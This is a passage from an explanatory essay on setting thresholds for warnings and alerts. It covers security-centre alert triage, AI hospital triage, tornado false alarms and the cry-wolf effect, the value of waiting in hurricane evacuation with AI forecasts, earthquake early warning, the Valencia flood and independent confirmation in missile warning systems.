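| First 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Next 150 | 2% | 3 |
| Last 300 | 0.1% | 0.3 |

Under the formula, the team should check the first 200 alerts. It can check only 50, so its capacity determines the threshold, which is the probability of the fiftieth alert. Ranking is still very valuable, because the team finds five of the 8.3 expected attacks by checking the top 50 alerts and would find fewer than one by checking 50 at random.

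A manager can also estimate the loss from leaving alerts unchecked. Skipping the middle 150 lets through three attacks, which lose 300 units, but saves 147 units by avoiding wasted checks, so the net loss is 153 units a day. An analyst who could check another 25 of those alerts would save about 25 units a day. If the alerts just below the cut-off had less than a 1% chance of being attacks, hiring another analyst to check them would waste money.

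A fixed budget keeps the team's workload steady. If the number of alerts doubles, the team gets twice as many as it planned for under a fixed score, but only the 50 most probable under a budget. But with a budget, the team still checks only 50 alerts a day when attacks become much more common, so the manager should also track how many alerts above p\* go unchecked.

Real security centres have far lower base rates than this example. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, 500 alerts a day would include one real attack every 20 days, and a team that checked 50 at random each day would find one about every 200 days. Analysts in that position could easily stop trusting the alerts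 as well as run out of time.

According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on their tools' severity scores. Each habit sets an unofficial threshold that nobody has checked against the consequences of error. The survey defines three measures that would reveal the problem: the false alarm rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. It also recommends testing a ranking tool on as many top-ranked alerts as analysts can handle in a day. For the team above, a tool that puts a real attack in 51st place is no use, even if it ranks the last 300 alerts perfectly. Few of the survey's 87 main studies tested their tools in working security centres, so it is still uncertain how much these tools reduce fatigue in practice.

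Hospitals face the same trade-off with alerts such as those from the Epic sepsis model. A projection from October 2026 suggests that, per 10,000 emergency department visits, AI-assisted triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients but wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more patients who are not critically ill.

These figures are estimates from *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026), a review of 27 studies. The reviewers applied published hit rates and false alarm rates to 10,000 hypothetical visits. Where a study gave no base rate, they typically assumed that 5% to 10% of patients were critically ill. The evidence that AI ranks patients better than conventional triage is more direct. In four studies of adults, the area under the ROC curve was 0.86 to 0.89 for AI and 0.74 to 0.80 for conventional triage.

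Even at the least favourable ends of both ranges, there would be ten extra false escalations for each miss avoided, which is probably worthwhile when the patient is critically ill. But Ashour and colleagues assumed that workload rises in proportion to the number of errors, so their projection leaves out alarm fatigue. A department with 200 visits a day would have one or two extra false escalations a day, which is unlikely to overwhelm staff unless they already receive more alerts from other systems than they can handle.

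### The moving threshold for tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service has changed its threshold for tornado warnings at least twice. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) examined warnings from 1986 to 2016. Forecasters issued a warning before 26% of tornadoes in 1986 and 70% in 2011. A new radar network probably accounts for much of the improvement in the early 1990s. In the late 1990s forecasters seem to have lowered their threshold, which led them to warn of many more tornadoes but hardly changed the share of warnings that were false alarms.

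The trend reversed in 2012. The share of tornadoes with a warning in advance fell to 53% in 2013 and 50% in 2016. The average lead time for those tornadoes was 15.6 minutes from 2012 to 2016, compared with 18.8 minutes over the previous 26 years. Brooks and Correia estimated that the forecasters' d′ had hardly changed, so they concluded that the threshold for issuing a warning had risen. Their case is convincing because tornadoes were similar in strength and duration before and after 2012, and warnings of severe thunderstorms, which the service was under no pressure to reduce, showed little or no change that year.

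The National Weather Service came under pressure to reduce false alarms after a tornado struck Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011. Frequent sirens had left many residents "desensitized or complacent", according to an investigation quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. The newspaper reports that between 2011 and 2015, the service's false alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70%, while its official detection rate fell from 75% to 58%.

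A rough calculation, assuming each warning covers one tornado, gives 75 hits and about 203 false alarms per 100 tornadoes for 2011, and 58 hits and about 135 false alarms for 2015. The service avoided about 68 false alarms but missed 17 more tornadoes, a ratio of about four to one. If false alarms had no effect on compliance, the trade would make sense only if a missed tornado were less than four times as bad as a false alarm. To protect as many people as before, compliance would have had to rise by nearly a third, for example from 50% to 65%.

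The calculation overstates the case against the service because it counts all tornadoes equally, and most of the extra misses were weak ones. The higher threshold is also not the only reason detection fell. Forecasters cut the usual length of a warning from 45 minutes to 30 at about the same time, so some warnings may have ended before the tornado formed. Even so, the change is hard to defend unless false alarms make people much less likely to take shelter.

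### The evidence for a cry-wolf effect

Researchers call this loss of response the cry-wolf effect, and they disagree about whether tornado warnings produce it. The most worrying evidence comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which compared US tornadoes from 1986 onwards in areas with different false alarm ratios. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, even after the researchers allowed for the tornadoes' strength and frequency and how much notice people had.

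Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, report that a 2006 analysis linked higher false alarm ratios to a 29% to 40% increase in casualties. This would be a strong reason to reduce false alarms if they caused the increase, but casualty records do not show whether anyone heard a warning and ignored it. Areas with high false alarm ratios may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, such as housing quality.

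An experiment can rule out such differences. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students decide whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 imaginary nights. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the cost-loss ratio (C/L) was 20%. A computer advised salting whenever the chance of frost reached a threshold, which ranged from 10% to 40% across groups.

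Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% increased the number of nights on which the computer advised salting from 45 to 56, and the number of false alarms from 29 (64% of those nights) to 38 (68%). Students who got the extra false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and made worse decisions. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes the effect as moderate.

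The experiment also tested Roulston and Smith's proposal to set the threshold above C/L. As Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) point out in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, lowering the false alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance. The students played for small prizes and made dozens of decisions in one sitting, whereas a household might hear a few tornado warnings a year and has much more at stake.

Surveys are closer to real warnings, but their results conflict. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that false alarms and misses both lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would respond to a future warning. If misses damage trust too, raising the threshold could reduce compliance instead of increasing it. However, the survey asked about a hypothetical warning, and people may not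 do what they predict.

Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 tornadoes and tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. In the statistical model, a county ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. The researchers urged "significant caution" in interpreting the result.

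Lim and colleagues found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people across 12 south-eastern states in 2016. Neither a county's false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. Each extra percentage point in their estimate raised the odds by 0.8%, so someone who put the ratio at 70% had odds about 50% higher than someone who put it at 20%. People who follow the weather closely may notice more false alarms and also take more precautions, which is a likelier explanation than false alarms making people more careful.

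### Why the studies disagree

A study of what people believe about false alarms can reach a different conclusion from a study of how many there were, partly because people do not know the false alarm ratio where they live. The people Lim and colleagues surveyed put it at 39% on average, when the true average for their counties was about 87%, and their estimates did not correlate with their own county's ratio. Trainor and colleagues found a similar gap. On a scale from 1 to 10, 65% of the people they interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2, although most of the areas had ratios above 50%.

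People also mean different things by a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a threat that did not develop as predicted, and 35% described a warning issued without good reason. Others thought of a siren test or a faulty siren. Near misses complicate the count further. If a tornado passes eight kilometres from a house, the Weather Service records a hit, but the family in the shelter may remember a false alarm. A family may also be glad of a warning that the service records as a false alarm because the storm brought down trees but produced no tornado.

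County averages are also a poor measure of what a household has experienced. The counties in the surveys by Lim and colleagues had about 12 or 13 warnings each in five years. If they all had the same underlying ratio of 87%, chance alone would give their recorded ratios a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 14 or 15 points, so chance may explain much of the difference between counties, which would make a real effect harder to detect.

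The 804 interviews in the study by Trainor and colleagues came from only 17 counties, so there were at most 17 different false alarm ratios to compare. The events ranged from violent tornadoes to storms that produced no tornado. If the stronger storms struck counties with lower ratios, people there may have sheltered because of what they saw outside.

The studies make some cry-wolf effect likely, but none measures a compliance curve that an agency could put into Roulston and Smith's model. The laboratory experiment is the best evidence that false alarms cause people to ignore advice, and it found no significant benefit from a threshold above C/L. An agency that wants to raise its threshold to preserve trust should therefore raise it only slightly and record how people respond, because the extra misses are much more certain than the extra compliance.

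### Reducing fatigue without raising the threshold

Stating the probability is the remedy with the best support. In the salting experiment, it improved decisions more than reducing the number of false alarms did. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of frost has not made a mistake if no frost comes, so people have less reason to stop trusting the forecasts. Roulston and Smith note that a probability also lets people apply their own C/L. The probability has to be calibrated, and a low one may not persuade people to act on its own. In an earlier version of the salting task, students given a probability often risked not salting when the chance of frost was only just high enough to justify it. A warning should therefore also include advice, such as "There is a 5% chance of flooding tonight, and we advise you to leave because the water would rise too fast for a later escape."

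Explaining false alarms takes little effort, but there is less evidence that it works. Trainor and colleagues noted that the Weather Service had no way to tell the public that a warning had been false, or why. Some of the people they interviewed believed forecasters had lied. A short message the next morning, saying radar had shown rotation but no tornado had reached the ground, might correct that impression. It is less clear that it would change behaviour, since people's definitions of a false alarm did not predict whether they took protective action.

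Forecasters can also warn fewer people each time. Until October 2007 the Weather Service issued tornado warnings for whole counties, and since then it has drawn them around the path of the storm. Brooks and Correia found that this change had little or no effect on detection or lead time. If the new area contains a quarter as many people as the old one, each false alarm disturbs only a quarter as many, but the false alarm ratio stays the same because it counts warnings rather than people. An agency that looks only at the ratio would miss this improvement. The benefit also depends on how the warning reaches people. If a county still sounds all its sirens, residents outside the danger area still get the false alarm.

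Removing duplicates helps mainly when a team can't check every alert. If the 500 alerts in the security team's queue come from only 125 separate incidents, and checking an incident takes no longer than checking an alert, the team can cover 40% of its queue instead of 10%. Hospitals can similarly silence repeat alerts about the same patient for a few hours. But a later alert may contain new evidence. A patient whose risk rises from 5% to 40% needs a second alert, so the software should silence repeats only while the risk stays about the same.

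## Acting early, waiting and acting in stages

The cost-loss rule (act when the probability p exceeds C/L) assumes that an official has only one chance to decide, but most officials have several. A mayor who gets a hurricane forecast on Monday can wait for a better one on Tuesday. By then the storm may have turned out to sea, but if it is still coming, the mayor has one day less to evacuate the town.

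### The value of waiting

Suppose a storm has a 30% chance of hitting a port, where it would cause a loss of 100. Protecting the port today costs 20 and prevents the whole loss. The ordinary rule is to protect now, because the 30% chance exceeds the C/L of 20%. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 30.

Tomorrow's forecast will be much sharper. It has a 0.3 chance of putting the probability at 90% and a 0.7 chance of putting it at about 4%. (The two average out to today's 30%, as they must if both forecasts are calibrated.) If protection costs 30 tomorrow, the port should buy it at 90% and go without at 4%. The expected cost of waiting is then:

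**(0.3 × 30) + (0.7 × 4.3) = 12**

Waiting is much cheaper than acting now, even though the price of protection rises by half overnight. If the price tripled to 60 instead, waiting would cost 21, so the port should act today. The two choices cost the same when tomorrow's price is about 57.

| Policy | Expected cost | Needless protections per 100 storms | Unprotected hits per 100 storms |
|---|---|---|---|
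| **Never protect** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Protect today** | 20 | 70 | 0 |
| **Wait, if protection costs 30 tomorrow** | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| **Wait, if protection costs 60 tomorrow** | 21 | 3 | 3 |

Waiting avoids protecting a port needlessly 67 times for every three extra times the port is hit unprepared. An official who expects to be blamed only for those three hits will act too early.

A simple formula shows how far the threshold can move. If tomorrow's forecast were certain to be right, the port would pay tomorrow's price only when the storm was really coming, so waiting would cost p multiplied by that price. The port should then act today only if

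**p > cost of protection today / cost of protection tomorrow**

If protection costs 30 tomorrow, the threshold for acting today is 20/30, or 67%. If it costs 60, the threshold is 33%. If tomorrow is too late, the port loses 100 instead of paying for protection, and the threshold is 20/100, which is C/L. The ordinary rule is therefore correct when the port cannot act later. Real forecasts are never certain, so the right threshold for acting today usually lies between C/L and the threshold based on tomorrow's price.

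### When to stop waiting

Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. The rule is to act as soon as the expected cost of acting now is no more than the expected cost of waiting and then making the best choice at every later step. An analyst solves the problem backwards, starting at the last moment when action is still possible, where the ordinary C/L rule applies. The analyst then uses what the official would do at that point to work out whether to wait at the step before, and so on back to the present.

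During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test for the American military, which wanted to inspect munitions without testing more of them than necessary. The observer multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive pieces of evidence, acts if the result rises above an upper threshold, dismisses the threat if it falls below a lower one, and otherwise keeps looking. No other test with the same error rates needs less evidence on average. For a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%, the thresholds are about 18 (0.90/0.05) and 0.105 (0.10/0.95). Three independent reports, each three times as likely if the threat is real as if it is not, give a ratio of 27, which justifies action. Two such reports give only 9, so the observer keeps looking.

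Inspection of Wald's shells could be delayed, but officials responding to a flood have a deadline. As it approaches, another observation becomes less useful, so the two thresholds should move closer together and meet at the ordinary action probability. An agency that demands the same strong evidence until the deadline is in effect choosing to do nothing in every doubtful case.

### A separate threshold for each step

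An official rarely has to choose between doing everything and doing nothing. The river town could take several measures, each with its own cost and benefit. The evacuation figures in this table come from the earlier example, and the others are invented for illustration.

| Step | Cost | Loss prevented if the flood comes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message telling residents to keep away from the river and be ready to go upstairs | £10,000 | £10 million | 0.1% |
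| Move patients out of the riverside hospital | £100,000 | £10 million | 1% |
| Evacuate the town | £1 million | £51 million | 2% |
| Flood farmland upstream to lower the river | £2 million | £10 million | 20% |

A council that treated these as one decision would either flood the farmland far too often or send the message far too late. The steps also affect one another's thresholds. If the message alone would prevent £10 million of the £51 million loss, the evacuation would prevent only the remaining £41 million, and its threshold would rise to about 2.4%.

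Some steps prevent no loss themselves but make it cheaper to wait. Suppose the port could pay 2 today to put crews on standby, which would reduce the cost of protection tomorrow from 60 to 30. The standby would cost 2 and waiting would cost 12, for a total of 14, compared with 20 for acting now and 21 for waiting unprepared. Such steps are most useful when the official can reverse them, as the port can by sending its crews home, and less useful when they do lasting damage, such as drowning a farmer's crop. Armed forces raise their alert levels in stages for similar reasons, but they face the added danger that an adversary may see the preparations and respond.

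Weather watches and warnings are a simple public version of the same scheme. The US National Hurricane Center issues a hurricane watch about 48 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds, and a warning about 36 hours before. A household can fill the car with petrol during the watch, when the storm may still miss, and leave during the warning.

### Agreeing the trigger in advance

Aid agencies have gone further by tying funding to forecasts. In the older system, donors paid after a disaster, once they had seen pictures of it. In forecast-based financing, an agency agrees in advance which forecasts will trigger funding, how much they will release and what the money will be spent on, so nobody has to argue about the evidence as a flood approaches. Agencies call it "acting in vain" when they release money and no disaster follows, and they decide in advance how often they can tolerate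 it.

In 2020, the United Nations' emergency fund used two triggers to respond in stages to floods on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. Agencies would get ready when a long-range forecast gave more than a 50% chance of a flood of a size expected once in five years. They would hand out aid when a five-day forecast put the river at least 0.85 metres above the official danger level. Forecasts met both triggers that July, and the fund released about $5 million. Some households received about $53 each, much of it before the flood peaked. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) found that these households were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that got nothing.

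If the long-range forecast was calibrated, the agencies would prepare unnecessarily about half the time when it only just met the trigger, and less often when it gave a higher probability. A 50% threshold looks high for a step that mainly meant drawing up lists and arranging payments. By the formula for p\*, it implies that being unprepared for a flood is no worse than preparing for one that doesn't come. A high threshold is easier to defend for the payments, because money spent on a false alarm is not available for the next flood. But $53 is not wasted on a poor family whose house stays dry, so a false alarm wastes less than it would with an evacuation.

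### Hurricanes and lead time

Hurricane evacuation is the best-studied case of waiting for a better forecast. Studies by the US Army Corps of Engineers estimate that evacuating the Miami area would take 20 to 30 hours, assuming that people comply, and families need time to prepare before they leave. Officials in large areas must therefore decide while the storm's path is still very uncertain.

Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, compared an official who applies the cost-loss rule afresh to each forecast with one who also considers how the forecasts will improve. They modelled storm movement using the historical tracks of 538 Atlantic storms from 1950 to 2002, as Lederer (2008) explains in *The Effect of Tropical Cyclone Characteristics on U.S. Landfall Probability*. The model divided the ocean into one-degree squares and estimated the chance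 that a storm would move from each square to the next in six hours. Preparation cost 10% of the loss it would prevent if the official began in time, but the cost of starting later rose to 100% as the storm arrived.

The official who anticipated better forecasts saved up to 6% of expected costs at Norfolk, Virginia, and up to 8% at Galveston, Texas. The savings were largest when preparation took between 24 and 60 hours, because waiting 6 to 12 hours in that period often provided useful new information. In 10,000 simulated storms, false alarms fell by about 25%, while late preparations and hits on unprepared targets increased slightly.

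The 8% saving is modest and came from a crude forecast that used only past tracks. The National Hurricane Center's forecasts are much better. Better forecasts could make waiting more valuable if they improve more over the next 12 hours, or less valuable if they are already good enough to act on. The result also depends on the 10% cost ratio. That ratio might suit a commander moving ships out of Norfolk, one of the examples, but a county with thousands of people on low ground would need its own figures.

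*Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (Regnier, 2008) shows how often acting early leads to false alarms. If officials accept no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane hits, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and over 90% in some places. The rates are this high because evacuation takes time, so officials must decide while the hurricane's track is still uncertain.

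A city that can evacuate faster can decide later, with better information. Regnier estimated that cutting the decision time for major population centres from 72 to 48 hours could save an average of hundreds of millions of dollars a year. *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, which used the Hurricane Center's forecasts from 2014 to 2018, found that in some regions each six hours saved could reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10%. More buses, or motorways with every lane running inland, might therefore prevent more needless evacuations than a higher threshold would, without adding misses.

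### What better AI forecasts change

AI forecasts offer a similar gain in time. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published results in *Nature* in August 2026 for a weather model that learns from large datasets. Its three-day hurricane forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Google DeepMind's announcement, *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), describes this as up to "an extra day of warning".

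A city can use the extra day in two ways. If it needs 72 hours to evacuate, it can now decide with roughly the accuracy it used to have at 48 hours, and so order fewer needless evacuations. Or it can keep its old standard of evidence and start a day earlier, which would help the people who take longest to move. Regnier's estimate for cutting lead time from 72 hours to 48 gives only a rough idea of what the first choice could be worth, because she assumed a different forecast and because an average error in kilometres does not translate directly into the chance that a storm will hit a particular city.

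The 2026 season supports the claim about tracks. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, through September 6, DeepMind's track forecasts beat the National Hurricane Center's official ones by as much as 30% at five days. A former branch chief at the center compiled the figures. DeepMind's advantage was greatest four and five days ahead, when large cities have to start planning. Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as accurate as the official ones. The figures cover the Pacific as well as the Atlantic, where the season's first hurricane did not form until October.

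That hurricane was Isaias. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted landfall in south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, as a Category 2 storm. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, according to an analysis in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026). The leading physics-based systems predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. Officials ordered evacuations in several counties of the Panhandle and Alabama (*Hurricane Isaias prompts evacuation orders for Florida, Alabama counties*, ABC News, 2026). An official who trusted the physics-based timing would have thought there was another day to wait. One storm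 proves little about the next, but this error shows why the value of waiting depends on the forecast of when a storm will arrive as well as where.

Dan Brown, who runs the Hurricane Center's operations, told AFP that individual AI models can "wildly flip" their forecasts from one run to the next. DeepMind's did so at first for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, although its errors for that storm were lower than any competitor's. These swings matter a great deal to anyone using a threshold. If a county evacuates the first time its chance of a hit reaches 10%, a forecast that swings between 3% and 12% every six hours will soon trigger an evacuation, while one that stays near 7% will not.

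When the forecast jumps from one model run to the next, human forecasters change the official forecast gradually. Lowry writes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for the consistency that evacuations depend on. This makes sense if the jumps usually reverse, since the latest run has then overshot and blending it with earlier runs gives a better probability. If the jumps usually last, smoothing delays a warning that people need. An agency can check past runs to see which is true.

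The DeepMind model can generate 1,000 possible scenarios for a storm, which could help officials decide whether to wait. If the storm hits a city in 150 of them, the raw chance is 15%, which the agency would still have to calibrate. Officials could also look at when the scenarios that hit the city separate from those that miss. If most of the misses have clearly turned away within 12 hours, waiting 12 hours will remove much of the uncertainty. If the hits and misses stay close together until the last day, waiting will use up time and bring little information. Regnier and Harr suggested in 2006 that forecasters predict how much their forecasts would improve, and large sets of scenarios make this much easier.

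### Earthquakes and the cost of a few seconds

An earthquake warning system has seconds to make the same choice between acting early and waiting. Its sensors detect the first, faster waves from an earthquake that has already begun, and it sends alerts meant to reach people before the slower, more damaging waves do. The damaging waves travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second, so waiting even a few seconds to confirm the evidence leaves everyone nearby without a warning.

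| Distance from the start of the earthquake | Damaging waves arrive after | Warning if the alert arrives after 8 seconds | Warning if it arrives after 18 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 6 seconds | None | None |
| 40 km | 11 seconds | 3 seconds | None |
| 80 km | 23 seconds | 15 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 160 km | 46 seconds | 38 seconds | 28 seconds |

Waiting ten seconds increases the radius within which people get no earthquake warning, from 28 to 63 kilometres. The shaking in most earthquakes is worst within this area.

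Large earthquakes pose a further problem because they take time to grow. Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, calculated the best possible warning times for an imaginary system with no delays. They assumed that nobody can tell from the first moments of a rupture how far it will spread. Strong shaking comes only from an earthquake that is very close, which leaves no time for a warning, or from one that has grown very large, which the system cannot detect until the growth has happened. They found that people who ask for an alert only before strong shaking will often get it too late, and that people willing to act on a forecast of weak shaking get longer and more reliable warnings.

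A second study, *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019), showed that even perfect knowledge of an earthquake's size and position would not remove the errors, because shaking varies a great deal between places at the same distance. A system that alerts people only when it expects damaging shaking will often miss it. Anyone who can tolerate false alarms does best to set the threshold well below the level that causes damage. A low threshold suits a person who only has to get under a table, but a factory that loses a day's output whenever it stops its machines may reasonably choose a higher one.

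ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs on the American west coast, follows this advice. On 24 June 2026 an earthquake of magnitude 5.6 struck Mendocino County, in northern California. The first alert gave its magnitude as 6.0 (Barmann, *Bay Area Wakes Up to Yet Another Earthquake Alert*, 2026). Probably more than a million people received alerts, and most of those in the San Francisco Bay Area felt nothing. A USGS scientist explained that the phone app MyShake sends alerts wherever even "weak" shaking is expected (ABC7 San Francisco, *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake*, 2026). This gives people near the epicentre more time but extends the area in which others get needless alerts. People very close to the epicentre would still probably have felt the earthquake before the alert reached them.

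Six months earlier, on 4 December 2025, the system had announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) confirms that no such earthquake took place and attributes the alert to a combination of issues. In a letter published by Kevin Mullin's office (2025), members of Congress complained that phones rang as far away as the Bay Area and asked what criteria the agency uses to send alerts.

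A stricter check would delay warnings of real earthquakes. A year before, a real earthquake of magnitude 5.7 had struck about 63 kilometres east of Carson City. The first message went out 16 seconds after the earthquake began and gave the correct magnitude (ShakeAlert, 2024). The damaging waves would have needed about 18 seconds to reach Carson City, so two more seconds of checking would have left the city with no warning, even if phones had received the message instantly.

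In Sichuan, China, in August 2026, a private institute's network sent out an alert for a magnitude 7.7 earthquake five seconds after the ground began to move. The estimate fell to 6.4 a second later and to 3.7 a second after that, according to Global Times' *False alarm* (2026). The true magnitude was 4.7. Waiting two seconds would have avoided a panic, though it would also have widened the zone without a warning by about 7 kilometres. If Minson and colleagues are right about how earthquakes grow, the first figure should have aroused suspicion anyway, because a magnitude 7.7 rupture lasts much longer than five seconds. The network could have sent a plain "take cover" at once and withheld the magnitude until the estimate settled.

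Google's Android earthquake warning system, which uses the motion sensors in ordinary phones, has rarely issued false alerts. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Allen, Barski and colleagues, 2025) reports three among 1,279 alerts. Thunderstorms caused two, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once caused the other. That count excludes failures to warn, and the system failed badly in February 2023, when a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Turkey at night. It first estimated the magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. The BBC reported in 2025 that the system sent only 469 of its loudest alerts, which override a phone's silent mode, although about 10 million people were close enough to need one. About half a million people got a quieter notice that would not have woken them. Google has since changed the software, and when rerun on the same earthquake,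 it sent the loud alert to 10 million phones.

The Android system has two alert levels, as a staged scheme should, but the upper one depended on an estimate that was far too low in the seconds when a warning could have helped. At four in the morning, waking people for a moderate earthquake would have done little harm compared with the harm the loud alert might have prevented.

### The Valencia flood

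On 29 October 2024, officials in eastern Spain had hours to warn people about flooding but sent their alert too late. Torrential rain flooded towns around the city of Valencia and killed more than 220 people in the province. Many of them died south of the city, where the Poyo ravine, which is usually dry, burst its banks.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 08:00 | The state weather agency raises its warning to red, the highest level |
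| About 12:20 | The emergency service puts towns along the ravine on alert after the river authority reports a rising flow |
| 16:13 | The river authority reports that the flow has dropped |
| 17:00 | The regional emergency committee meets |
| 18:43 | The river authority reports a flow of 1,686 cubic metres a second |
| 20:11 | The regional government sends an alert to mobile phones across the province |

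Many of the victims were already dead when the message reached their phones. It told people to avoid travelling but did not tell them to go upstairs or stay out of underground garages.

The regional government blamed the river authority, which had sent no message about the ravine for two and a half hours while the flow rose enormously. The authority replied that its gauge readings had been public throughout. During those hours the committee was preoccupied with a dam on another river that seemed close to failing. Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, the judge investigating the deaths, did not accept that officials had lacked information. In March 2025 she named the region's former interior minister, Salomé Pradas, and her deputy as suspects, and wrote that the alert was late and its content mistaken. She thought the deaths could have been avoided, though not the damage to property. Both officials have denied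 wrongdoing. The region's president, Carlos Mazón, who had spent much of the afternoon of the flood at a restaurant, announced his resignation in November 2025.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how early a message would have been justified. Suppose an alert reached two million people and cost each of them €5 in time and worry, or €10 million in all. If it would save 100 lives in a catastrophic flood, and society will spend €2 million to prevent a death, the alert would be worth €200 million in such a flood. Sending it is then justified once the probability of that flood reaches 5%. Telling everyone to stay at home all day might cost €50 each, which would raise the threshold to 50% if it saved the same number of lives. The red warning in the morning may not have justified closing the province, but it probably justified a message telling people to keep away from ravines and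 basements. By 17:00, when towns upstream were already flooding and residents were calling for help, the case for acting was overwhelming.

Waiting is useful only if new information will arrive and somebody will act on it. The gap in the river authority's messages suggests that the committee hadn't made sure of this. The last report before the gap had described a falling flow, and the officials seem to have taken the silence that followed as a sign that nothing had changed. A rule agreed in advance could have guarded against this by requiring someone to check the gauge every 15 minutes during a red warning and to send the alert if no reading came back.

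## Missile warnings and independent confirmation

Officers who watch for nuclear missiles have far less time than the committee in Valencia had. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine off the coast takes much less. Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so every warning so far has been false. A country that missed a real attack could lose its government and many of its weapons, but acting on a false warning could be even worse, because it would start a nuclear war.

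If launching on a false alarm is 99 times as bad as failing to launch before the enemy's missiles land, p\*, the threshold for launching, is a 99% probability that the attack is real. There is a good case for a threshold that high, since a country with submarines at sea can still retaliate after an attack. Because real attacks are so rare, no single sensor's warning is likely to raise the probability to 99%.

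### How independent evidence multiplies

Suppose the chance that an attack is under way is one in a million before any sensor reports one. A satellite then reports missiles, and such a report is 1,000 times as likely during an attack as at other times. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio raises the probability of an attack to about 0.1%. If a radar with the same likelihood ratio also reports missiles, the probability rises to 50%. A third such report would raise it to 99.9%.

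As before, this holds only if the sensors' mistakes are independent. If both reports pass through the same faulty computer, the second will always follow the first, so it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.1%. Many real systems fall between these extremes. The table assumes that each sensor detects every attack and gives a false report in 1 out of 1,000 cases when there is no attack.

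| Share of each sensor's false reports that have a shared cause | Probability of an attack after both report one |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 0.1% | 33% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 1% |
| All | 0.1% |

A shared cause behind just one false report in 100 removes most of the benefit of the second sensor.

A sensor also provides evidence when it detects nothing. If satellites would detect 99% of large attacks, a lack of detection reduces the odds of such an attack by a factor of about 100. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) notes that American warning satellites reportedly detected every Scud missile that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, but that their most important use had been to assure policymakers that nobody had launched anything.

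The base rate of one in a million is little more than a guess. After two independent reports, the chance of an attack would be 9% if the base rate were one in 10 million and 91% if it were one in 100,000. Past alarms cannot show which rate is right. Even 3,850 alarms without an attack, roughly the number that American officers evaluated in 18 months around 1980, would be consistent with any base rate up to about 1 in 1,300.

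The base rate also changes with events. If a crisis raised it to one in 10,000, a single report would mean a 9% chance of an attack, and two would mean a 99% chance. Officers are right to take political tension into account, but doing so makes the same technical fault more dangerous in a crisis.

### Two kinds of sensor and three levels of conference

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a public report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes the American system in detail. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and ground radars later track the missile. Officials call this dual phenomenology, meaning that the two sensors detect different physical effects. A false alarm from one type of sensor should therefore not appear on the other. For example, a fire that resembles rocket exhaust in satellite data should not produce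 a radar track.

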